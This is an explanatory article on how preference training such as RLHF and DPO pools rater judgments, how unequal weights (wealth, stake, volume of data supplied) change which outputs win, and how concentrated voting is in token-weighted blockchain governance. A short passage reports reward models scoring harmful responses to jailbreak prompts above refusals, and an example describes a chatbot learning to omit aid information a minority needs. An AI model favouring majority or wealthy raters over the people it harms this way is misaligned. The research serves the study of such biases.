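# Whose preferences a trained model learns when feedback is weighted by wealth or stake

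## Preference training and stake-weighted voting

Preference training tunes a language model on human judgments of which of its outputs is better. It comes after pre-training, in which a developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A pre-trained model continues documents; preference training helps turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The raters who supply the judgments may be paid annotators or ordinary users, and some of them influence the result far more than others. This raises the question of whose preferences the finished model reflects, particularly if wealthier raters have more influence. Blockchain projects have weighted votes by money for years, and their experience is relevant, though only as an analogy.

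### From a rater's choice to an updated model

The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For example, a user might ask whether to repay a mortgage early. The model writes two answers, a short recommendation and a list of considerations, and a rater picks the list. The developer stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

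From these records the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any output a score. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, under which the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model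 is reliable only for outputs similar to those it was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can skip the separate reward model. For any set of scores, a known formula gives the language model that best trades reward against drift from the starting model. Rearranged, the formula expresses an output's score in terms of the ratio between its probabilities under the tuned and starting models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts that ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model to the raters' choices in one step. An implicit reward model remains, so in the idealized case DPO treats disagreement among raters the same way as training with a separate reward model does.

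Preference training can rely on a small number of people. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, across about 33,000 prompts. Raters then preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

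Developers have adopted other methods since, but they still use human comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. One major provider also uses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference judgments and rubrics (written lists of criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stage of training.

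### Why pooling judgments amounts to a vote

Raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. If ten raters compare the same two outputs and six choose A, a reward model that can give each output any score fits their choices best by scoring A 0.41 higher. That gap corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater chooses A. In effect, the scores record a vote of six to four, and further training pushes the language model toward A.

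*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard view among developers, which treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The choices alone cannot confirm this view. Ten people who all want the same thing but choose wrongly 40% of the time produce the same expected split, and so the same fitted scores, as six who firmly want brevity and four who firmly want detail. Pooling the choices removes error in the first case, but in the second it lets the majority outvote the four who want detail.

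Some evidence supports the noise reading. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in training, so most of what they had learned was common to the pool. But these contractors had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people outside the pool. Ouyang and colleagues described their model, InstructGPT, as aligned to a specific group rather than to human values in general.

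Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) set out the voting view in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They argue that when raters disagree, fitting one reward model already combines their preferences, but in a "rather intransparent or flawed" way. They want developers to choose the method of combination deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. One proposal is to have a jury rank the outputs for each prompt, then merge the rankings by an explicit rule before any training starts.

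By 2026, researchers had identified the voting rule that standard training applies as the Borda count, which ranks each output by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit produces this ranking. For example, five raters might compare three answers, with every pair compared equally often. Three raters rank a blunt answer first, a balanced one second and an evasive one last. Two rank the balanced answer first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last. The blunt answer beats each rival by three to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The balanced answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of those with the evasive one, so it wins 70% overall and receives the highest score.

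Many developers, however, reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority label before training. This produces a Copeland rule, which counts the pairwise contests each answer wins, and the blunt answer ranks first. A step in data preparation that few would think of as political has changed the outcome without anyone changing their opinion. An and Du (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, acts as an implicit rule for combining preferences whether or not its designers intended one.

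### Votes weighted by stake

In a stake-weighted vote, each participant's vote counts in proportion to the tokens or money they hold or lock up. This is the default in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run services on public blockchains and let holders of a tradable token vote on proposals, such as moving money out of the treasury or changing a fee. The software records balances at a set moment, counts votes over several days and carries out a successful proposal automatically after a delay. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, put the treasuries of the major DAOs at more than $8 billion.

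In a three-person example, Ann holds 55 tokens, Ben holds 30 and Cara holds 15. Ann supports a proposal that Ben and Cara oppose. It would fail two to one if each person had one vote, but it passes 55 to 45 when votes are weighted by stake, however strongly Ben and Cara object.

People accept such a rule because accounts on a public blockchain cost almost nothing to create, while tokens cost money. If each account had one vote, Ann could open two more accounts and win by three to two. Douceur named this tactic in *The Sybil Attack* and showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. When votes are weighted by stake, new accounts give Ann no extra votes, since 55 tokens carry 55 votes whether they sit in one account or in 55.

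Stake-weighted voting gives control to the wealthy, and softening the weighting tends to bring back the original problem of people gaining votes by opening more accounts. Suppose each account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. Ann now has 7.4 votes against a combined 9.4, and the proposal fails. If she spreads her tokens over 55 accounts, she has 55 votes again. Bennett and colleagues proved that ordinary per-account fees do not prevent this, because under any rule based on account balances alone, an attacker who splits holdings gains power at least in proportion to wealth. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) likewise says it is hard to resist both Sybil attacks and plutocracy when voting power depends mainly on one factor.

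This justification applies only partly to preference training. A developer that hires and screens its contractors has a fair idea of who they are, so it doesn't need stake to tell one person with fifty accounts from fifty people. The justification is stronger when the feedback comes from anonymous users clicking on a preferred answer, because the developer knows less about who they are.

### How one person comes to count for more

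Some weights are set openly, as when a DAO publishes its voting formula. A developer could do the same by multiplying certain raters' terms in the training loss. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group might deserve more weight. Such weighting violates anonymity, a standard democratic requirement that swapping two voters' ballots leave the result unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues point out that anonymity rules out all weighted voting. They leave open whether it should apply to AI developers, who may have reason to trust experienced raters more or to discount raters who copy one another.

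Voting weight can also be bought. If Ben buys six of Ann's tokens, the proposal fails by 51 to 49, even though nobody has changed their mind. Bennett and colleagues report that in November 2023 an attacker accumulated the tokens of a project called Indexed Finance to seize control of it, and the project burned its own treasury in defense. In the InstructGPT pipeline, by contrast, the developer paid the raters. Customers still had an indirect influence, because the training prompts came largely from people using OpenAI's models, so their concerns determined what the raters judged.

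The amount of data each person supplies also acts as a weight, and it is the easiest one to overlook. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the team's data. The team weighted every comparison equally, so people who supplied more comparisons had more influence. In *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on training a model to answer questions using a web browser, the top five of 56 contractors provided around half of the data. On average, each of the five counted about ten times as much as each of the other 51.

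Both teams disclosed these figures, and neither had intended to give a few people so much influence. Whether this did any harm depends on whether the busiest raters wanted different things from the rest. Bai and colleagues vetted their most prolific workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on whether their choices were typical, so the vetting could not show whether their preferences differed from other raters'.

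### Limits of the analogy

Token holders choose policies or, in some systems, rule on facts, such as whether an event took place or whether an entry belongs on a list (a token-curated registry). A bad decision may lower the price of the tokens they own. Raters compare two pieces of text, usually for pay, and may never use the resulting model. Evidence about how token holders behave is therefore weak evidence about how raters behave. The arithmetic of unequal weights transfers much better, because in both settings a participant with more weight has more influence on the pooled result.

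*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) explains why the arithmetic of voting needs care when applied to preference training. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In preference training, raters see only a few samples from an unlimited range of prompts and outputs, with no guarantee about who judges what. To save money, the InstructGPT team collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. Those pairs had no set of votes to tally, so the reward model combined judgments across similar comparisons.

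Unlike an election, which picks a winner, preference training produces a way to score outputs that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalization: to new outputs, to new prompts and to people outside the pool. A large token holder decides the proposal on the ballot, but a rater who supplies a tenth of the comparisons and always favors long answers about cooking could also raise the scores of long answers about tax law.

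Generalization can also produce results that no standard voting rule allows. Halpern and colleagues prove that when a reward model computes scores from a limited set of features, the best overall fit can score B above A even though every rater prefers A, because other comparisons outweigh that one. The theorem does not show that such cases are common in deployed models.

Later training may then enlarge a narrow margin. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, Rafailov and colleagues' formula turns the earlier six-to-four split into a tuned model that chooses A 60% of the time when the drift penalty has a strength of 1. At a strength of 0.1, the model chooses A 98% of the time and the minority's preferred answer only 2%.

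Researchers disagree about how much strategic voting threatens preference training. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing there than in ordinary voting, because there are so many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring rule rather than a winner. Conitzer and colleagues take it more seriously. In their example, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10. A third thinks it deserves 3 but reports 0, which lowers the average from 5 to 4. This tactic requires numerical ratings and some idea of what the others will report. A contractor working alone who chooses between two texts usually has neither, but members of an organized group can at least tell one another how they intend to vote.

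## How a rater's weight changes what the model learns

Unequal weights can reverse the result of preference training even when every rater answers honestly. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, A and B. Ten of them hold 60% of the total weight, and each prefers A with probability 0.9. The other 90 hold 40%, and each prefers A with probability 0.2. Each of the ten therefore counts as much as 13.5 of the others. Weighting raises A's expected share of the choices from 27% to 62%, so A becomes the preferred answer instead of B.

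### The weighted loss

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for one choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, so confident mistakes cost the most. Weighting multiplies each rater's term by that rater's weight:

loss = −Σ wᵢ [cᵢ ln σ(g) + (1 − cᵢ) ln(1 − σ(g))]

Here g is the score of A minus the score of B, and σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g) is the predicted chance that a rater picks A. Rater i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 if that rater picked A and 0 if they picked B.

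Raising g lowers the loss for everyone who picked A and raises it for everyone who picked B. The minimum lies where the two effects cancel, which happens when Σ wᵢ(σ(g) − cᵢ) = 0. Rearranging gives

σ(g) = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The right-hand side is the weighted preference share, the fraction of total weight, not of people, that favors A. Call it q. Solving for the score gap gives

g = ln(q / (1 − q))

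The gap between A's and B's scores is the log-odds of the weighted share. With equal weights, the expected share in the example is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the gap is about −1.0, so B scores higher. With the unequal weights, the share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the gap is +0.49, so A scores higher.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proves the equal-weight version of this result and shows that the minimum is unique as long as the choices are not unanimous. If they are unanimous, no finite gap between the scores minimizes the loss, so the gap keeps growing until something else stops it. The proof also works for unequal weights, because giving a comparison a weight of 3 has the same effect on the loss as entering it three times.

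An ordinary loss sums over comparisons, so raters who supply more comparisons count for more. To give each rater an equal say, the developer has to divide each rater's terms by the number of comparisons that rater supplied. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) do this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* before applying any deliberate weights. They point out that the resulting weighted loss is equivalent to picking a rater with probability proportional to weight and then picking one of that rater's comparisons at random.

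One experiment shows that reweighting the same judgments can change a trained model. Researchers took a public dataset of conversations that records who each rater is. They weighted raters by their chance of selection for a 145-person panel matched to the US adult population on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They then tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared the models' behavior with 75 principles drawn from a representative panel of Americans. The weighted version matched the principles better than the unweighted one under all six methods of ranking the models, and the advantage grew with model size. The weighting also evened out how many comparisons each person contributed, so demographic balance may explain only part of the gain.

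### When weights distort and when they only add noise

Very unequal weights do not necessarily change what a model learns. Let pᵢ be rater i's chance of preferring A. Then the expected effect of weighting is

weighted share − unweighted share = Cov(w, p) / mean(w)

The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive when raters with more weight tend to like A more, negative when they tend to like it less, and zero when weight and preference are unrelated. The identity follows because the weighted share is the mean of w × p divided by the mean of w, and the covariance is the mean of w × p minus the product of the means of w and p. In the example, the mean of w × p is 0.62, the mean weight is 1 and the mean of p is 0.27, so the covariance is 0.35. This equals the difference between the weighted share, 0.62, and the unweighted share, 0.27.

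If a developer assigned the same weights by lottery, the expected share would stay at 0.27. Weighting shifts the expected share only when the people with more weight have different preferences from everyone else, and this can vary between pairs of outputs. If rich and poor raters agree about two explanations of long division but disagree about two answers on inheritance tax, weighting by wealth might have no effect on which explanation scores higher but a large effect on which tax answer does.

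Weights that are unrelated to preferences still make the result less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective number of raters, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

effective number = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the 100 raters this is 10,000 / 378, or about 26. If each rater makes one choice and weight is unrelated to preference, the typical sampling error in A's share rises from 4.4 percentage points to 8.6. Recruiting more raters reduces this error but not the 35-point shift in the original example, because a larger pool with the same pattern of weights and preferences has the same covariance.

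The shift equals the correlation between weight and preference, times the standard deviation of p, times √(n / effective number − 1), where n is the number of raters. In the example, that is 1 × 0.21 × 1.67 = 0.35. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1 and the standard deviation of a probability cannot exceed 0.5, developers can check their data by calculating the largest possible shift from the weights alone. If 100 raters have an effective number of 80, weighting cannot move any expected share by more than 25 percentage points, whatever the raters prefer. The limit falls to about 5 points at an effective number of 99 but rises to 83 points at 26, which is too high to be reassuring.

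### From a small gap to nearly all the output

A score gap of 0.49 looks modest, and the reward model is in fact reporting a fairly close contest. The next stage of training, in which the developer tunes the language model to earn high scores, makes it much less close. The penalty for departing from the starting model uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If tuning reaches its optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B are

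tuned odds = starting odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1 / penalty strength)

With equal starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.1, the formula raises 0.62 / 0.38 to the tenth power. This gives odds of about 134 to 1, so the model produces A 99% of the time. With equal weights, A's share of the judgments is 27% instead of 62%, and the same formula gives A a chance of about 1 in 21,000.

The table shows how often the tuned model produces A, again with equal starting odds.

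| Weighted share for A | Penalty strength 1 | Penalty strength 0.5 | Penalty strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 27% | 12% | 0.005% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.62 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

Tuning aims for the highest average score, which a model gets by always giving the better-scoring of two answers. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it producing the other one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of an answer that 51% of raters prefer. With no penalty, the optimal model gives that answer every time. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

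The 100-rater example assumes equal starting odds for simplicity, but the starting model can matter as much as the raters. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of complete responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because the probability of a text falls quickly with its length. If the starting model in the example produced A only 1% of the time, tuning would raise that to 57% instead of 99%, and if it produced A once in 10,000 times, tuning would raise that to only about 1%. Heavily weighted raters therefore gain most when the model already produces what they like reasonably often. Developers may also stop training before it reaches the optimum, which weakens but does not eliminate the effect.

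Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output, designed so that the optimal model produces each answer in proportion to the preference the reward model assigns it. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced their measure of mismatch between the language model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. The tuned model's text became somewhat less predictable and more than twice as long. In the 100-rater example, a perfect version of this method would produce A 62% of the time. This would remove the amplification but keep the effect of the weighting, since A would get 27% if every rater counted equally.

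### Many outputs and the weighted Borda count

With more than two outputs, the reward model has to fit many comparisons at once. If it can assign any score to each output, the best fit makes each output's average predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn rival equal to the weighted share of such contests it actually wins. An output with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the outputs by weighted win rate. This ranking is a Borda count in which each rater counts in proportion to their weight.

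*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) established the unweighted result for preference training with mixed groups of raters. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The weighted version requires that comparisons cover all pairs evenly and that each rater's share of the weight stays the same from pair to pair. If heavily weighted raters judge only some of the pairs, their extra weight affects the win rates only for those pairs.

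The Borda count gives some protection against a group with a lot of weight, because it favors compromises. In the earlier example of the blunt, balanced and evasive answers, the balanced one came first although three of the five raters preferred the blunt one. It would still come first if the blunt answer's supporters were a few people with 60% of the weight. They would need more than two-thirds of the weight to make the blunt answer win.

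That protection depends on which outputs the raters see. Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose the model writes four versions of the blunt answer, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each blunt version now wins 54% of its comparisons, and the balanced answer wins only 52%. The heavy group gets its first choice with the same 60% of the weight, because most of the balanced answer's comparisons are now against blunt answers, which that group prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbors, although someone still has to decide what counts as close.

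### What other losses would do

A developer who dislikes the Borda count can choose a different loss. An and colleagues built one smooth loss that imitates the Copeland voting rule, which ignores margins of victory, and another that imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. They tested both on simulated preferences over five to nine options. When one option beat every other head to head, the standard loss often failed to pick it. The Copeland loss picked it when that option's lead was stable, and the Kemeny loss always did. The tests used one adjustable score per option, with no human raters or language models, so they show which rule each loss implements but not how well it would work in a real system.

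For a single pair, all three losses favor whichever output has more than half of the weight behind it, so none of them would help the 90 light raters. With more outputs, the Copeland and Kemeny rules can be worse for light raters than the Borda count. If a group with just over half of the weight agrees on a ranking, it wins every pairwise contest, and both rules adopt its ranking in full. In the three-answer example, a group could put the blunt answer first with 51% of the weight under either rule, but would need 67% under the Borda count. The Copeland loss also ignores how close a contest was. An and colleagues had to add a stabilizing term to keep the score gap finite. As that term shrinks, the gap grows without limit unless the weight is split evenly.

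Unequal weights make it harder to choose a loss. A loss that makes the model pick the option that beats all others is attractive when each rater is one person with one vote, but it gives a few raters complete control if they hold most of the weight.

### The gap between the result and average welfare

Pairwise choices show which answer a rater prefers but give little information about how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer to see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. A small benefit to the majority outweighs a large loss to the students who need the grant to afford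 college. Wealthier families have more influence because they make up most of the customers, even though no one weighted the feedback by wealth.

If raters always choose the output they like better, an output's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A rater who desperately wants one answer adds no more to its count than a rater who likes it slightly better than the rest. Raters can therefore gain influence by acquiring weight but not by caring more. Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as only partly a defect, since a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when disagreement among raters takes the same form for every output. The Pell Grant case does not meet that condition, because opinions differ far more about the grant than about the alternatives.

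Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit can be lost this way. They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each output, and that the chance of choosing one output over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably users choose the output that benefits them more. At β = 5, a user who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers, in the worst case, so a distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average benefit that was possible.

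When each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

however many users take part. The limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. The proof balances a small group that cares a great deal against a large group that cares a little. At β = 5, suppose 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison between the special answer and another then comes out almost exactly even. A user in the small group picks the special answer 99.3% of the time, about 49 points above an even split, while a user in the large group picks the other answer 62% of the time, about 12 points above. The small group's choices lean four times as far, but the large group has four times as many people. The special answer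 delivers about two and a half times the average benefit of the others, but the data give no sign of which answer it is.

Standard RLHF does not reach this limit. Without a restriction on departing from the starting model, its distortion can be about twice the minimum when β is large, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the square of the minimum, which is 6.4 at β = 5. With the restriction, distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when most comparisons involve an output that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model then scores the other outputs mainly by how they compare with that one, and ranks them incorrectly. The restriction forces the tuned model to choose among these misranked outputs. How often each output appears in the data therefore also acts as a kind of weight, and it can do harm even if every rater counts equally.

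Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It skips the scores and trains a model whose answers would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival model that stays equally close to the starting point. But it does not correct for unequal weights. Weighting raters is equivalent to sampling them in proportion to their weight, so the guarantee then covers the weighted average of benefits instead of the average across people. In the 100-rater example at β = 5, the stated probabilities imply that the average person gets 0.21 more from B, while the weighted average favors A by 0.15. Without a penalty, Nash learning would produce A every time, as its objective requires. Weights based on how much people care could in principle bring the result closer to average welfare, but weights based on money would do so only to the extent that people with more money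 also care more.

One way to avoid this conflict is to stop giving everyone the same answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a method that trains one model to respond differently to users from different groups. It achieves the minimum distortion within every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A group that supplies little data gets a less precise result, but larger groups don't outvote it. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Unequal weights within a group remain a problem, and the method would not suit questions that a developer wants the model to answer the same way for everyone.

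### How a heavy rater's taste reaches new prompts

So far each output has had its own score, but a real reward model computes scores from features of the text, such as length, tone or the presence of a warning, including for prompts no rater has seen. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) model each rater's reward as shared features multiplied by personal numbers that express how much that rater likes each feature. They use this structure to learn separate reward models for different people from limited data, but it also helps explain what happens when a developer trains only one reward model.

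A single reward model has only one set of numbers for scoring answers. When score gaps are small and all raters judge similar comparisons, the fitted numbers are close to the weighted average of the raters' own. Suppose the ten heavy raters, who have 60% of the total weight, add 1 point for every extra hundred words, and the 90 light raters, who have 40%, subtract 0.5. The pooled model adds about 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, so it prefers longer answers. With equal weights it would subtract about 0.35. If the model treats length the same way everywhere, it will also prefer longer answers about medicine or contract law, even if the heavy raters only judged recipes.

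A more flexible model can learn that people want long recipes and short legal answers, provided someone has judged legal answers. Spillover from other topics should therefore be largest where a topic has little feedback of its own to correct the model's general habits. Developers are also least likely to notice it there, because they have few judgments to check the scores against.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence that judgments carry over in this way. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters were asked to choose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on a separate set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases,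 the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The two sets of raters differed in their instructions rather than their tastes, and the experiment tried only one mixture, so it doesn't show how the result would change as one side gained weight.

The same researchers also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects the judgments. In one version, the text of the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the two combined. Without knowing anything about the raters, a developer could use this method to find prompts on which they disagree. But the predicted range would still reflect the weights, so in the 100-rater example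 it would show a pool that leans toward A and would not show that 90 of the 100 people lean toward B.

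## How concentrated voting power becomes in token votes

A handful of accounts usually decides a token vote. In a typical DAO, voting power is about as concentrated as if four people had equal votes, even if thousands of accounts hold tokens. DAOs are a good place to measure this because public records show each account's voting power and how it votes.

### Three measures of concentration

Researchers mostly use three measures, which can make the same vote look very different. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across a whole group. It is the average gap between the holdings of two members picked at random, where the same member can be picked twice, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and almost 1 if one member of a large group holds everything. For Ann, Ben and Cara, who hold 55, 30 and 15 tokens, it is 0.27.

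The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of everyone's squared shares. Here it is 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415. The effective number of voters is one divided by the HHI, calculated in the same way as the effective number of raters, so these three people count as about 2.4 equal voters. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of participants who together hold more than half of the voting power. Here it is 1, because Ann holds 55%.

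If 997 people with empty accounts joined the group, the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.998, but the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient would stay the same. Many blockchain accounts hold very little, so a high Gini coefficient is weak evidence of who can win a vote.

### Four effective voters

*Systematizing DAO Governance*, by Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), has the most recent figures. They started with all 7,864 organizations listed on Tally, a platform for blockchain votes. After removing tests, duplicates and organizations whose tokens they could not match to market prices, they had 54 DAOs, 52 of them with data on delegates. A delegate is an account that votes with tokens assigned to it. In many DAOs, tokens carry no votes until their owner assigns them to a delegate, which may be the owner's own account.

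The table shows how delegated voting power was distributed on October 5, 2026. The two right-hand columns give each measure's extremes, which may come from different DAOs.

| Measure | Median DAO | Least concentrated | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.252 | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| Effective number of voters (1 / HHI) | 4 | 42 | 1 |
| Largest delegate's share | 41.6% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 97.8% | 39.3% | 100% |
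| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 15 | 1 |

Only 25 of these 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year. One person can also control several delegate accounts, in which case voting power is more concentrated than the table shows.

Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, found almost the same concentration in a much larger dataset. They collected the votes cast in 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024 on Snapshot, a platform where voting is free. They averaged the results for each DAO by week. The median HHI was 0.237, which again means about four effective voters, and the top three voters cast 68% of the votes on average.

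Having more members does not seem to spread voting power more evenly. Madhwal and colleagues found that DAOs with more valuable tokens tended to have more token holders and delegates, but found no clear tendency for their voting power to be less concentrated.

### Why counts for the same DAO differ

Some well-known DAOs look much less concentrated than the median. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) used blockchain data up to June 2025 to count how many delegates it took to control half of the delegated power. It took 16 in Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, and 13 in Compound, which runs a lending service, but only one in ENS, which manages a system of readable names for blockchain accounts. The Gini coefficient was 0.99 in all three, so it did not reflect this difference.

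Uniswap and Compound are unusual, since the highest Nakamoto coefficient in the 2026 sample was 15. The result also depends on what researchers count. In Compound, 19 addresses held more than half of all tokens, and 13 delegates held half of the delegated power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that about three voters cast most of the votes in a typical Compound decision. These counts come from different dates, and each covers a smaller set of tokens than the one before: all tokens in existence, those assigned to a delegate, and those used in a vote.

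Delegated power can also be more widely spread than ownership. Eight or fewer addresses held half of Uniswap's tokens, while it took 16 delegates to reach half of its delegated power. This is probably because some of the biggest holdings are never used to vote. Pahari and colleagues estimate that 37% of Uniswap's tokens sit in its own treasury. The votes cast were much more concentrated. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found that across 48 Uniswap votes between September 2020 and April 2022, the top voter cast an average of 46% of the votes and the top two cast 65%.

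### From owning tokens to deciding votes

Low turnout can make a small holding decisive. In the median DAO studied by Madhwal and colleagues, voters used only 4.3% of the token supply, so someone with 2.2% of all tokens would have a majority of the votes cast. A quorum, the minimum amount of voting power that must take part, is supposed to prevent this. But *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) explains that DAOs tend to set low quorums or none at all because participation is so low. Madhwal and colleagues identified 38 DAOs whose delegates together had enough voting power to reach the quorum. In 24 of these, the largest delegate could reach it alone, although other delegates could still outvote them. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum exceeded all the delegated power combined, so no proposal could pass until owners delegated more tokens.

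Many token owners could not vote even if they wanted to. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries and found that 36 required accounts to register before voting. On average, owners had registered only 21% of the tokens eligible to vote. Many of the rest were on exchanges or in lending services, which hold tokens for customers but usually give them no way to vote. Letting the exchanges vote with those tokens would also be a problem. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap in 2022, it withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake.

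Fifteen of the 48 DAOs also require voters to stake their tokens, which means locking them up for a period. This discourages people from buying tokens just to win one vote and then selling them. To give more power to committed owners, some DAOs give the most votes and the largest share of profits to people who lock their tokens for as long as four years, but many owners don't want to wait that long. Intermediary companies lock the tokens for them, pass on most of the profits and give them a substitute token that they can sell at any time, but the companies keep the votes. One of these companies, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, and 46% in Frax. Two others control 57% in Angle and 65% in Balancer.

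Delegation is supposed to help busy owners by letting someone better informed vote for them, but its effect on concentration varies. Pahari and colleagues found that in about a fifth of the DAOs, the top ten accounts had at least 5 percentage points more of the voting power with delegation than without it. The difference reached 19.5 points in Gitcoin, which funds public software projects. It was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, so delegation cannot be the main cause of concentration everywhere. Messias and Ide partly blame websites such as Tally that list the most powerful delegates first, which brings them still more votes. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a different order would change people's choices.

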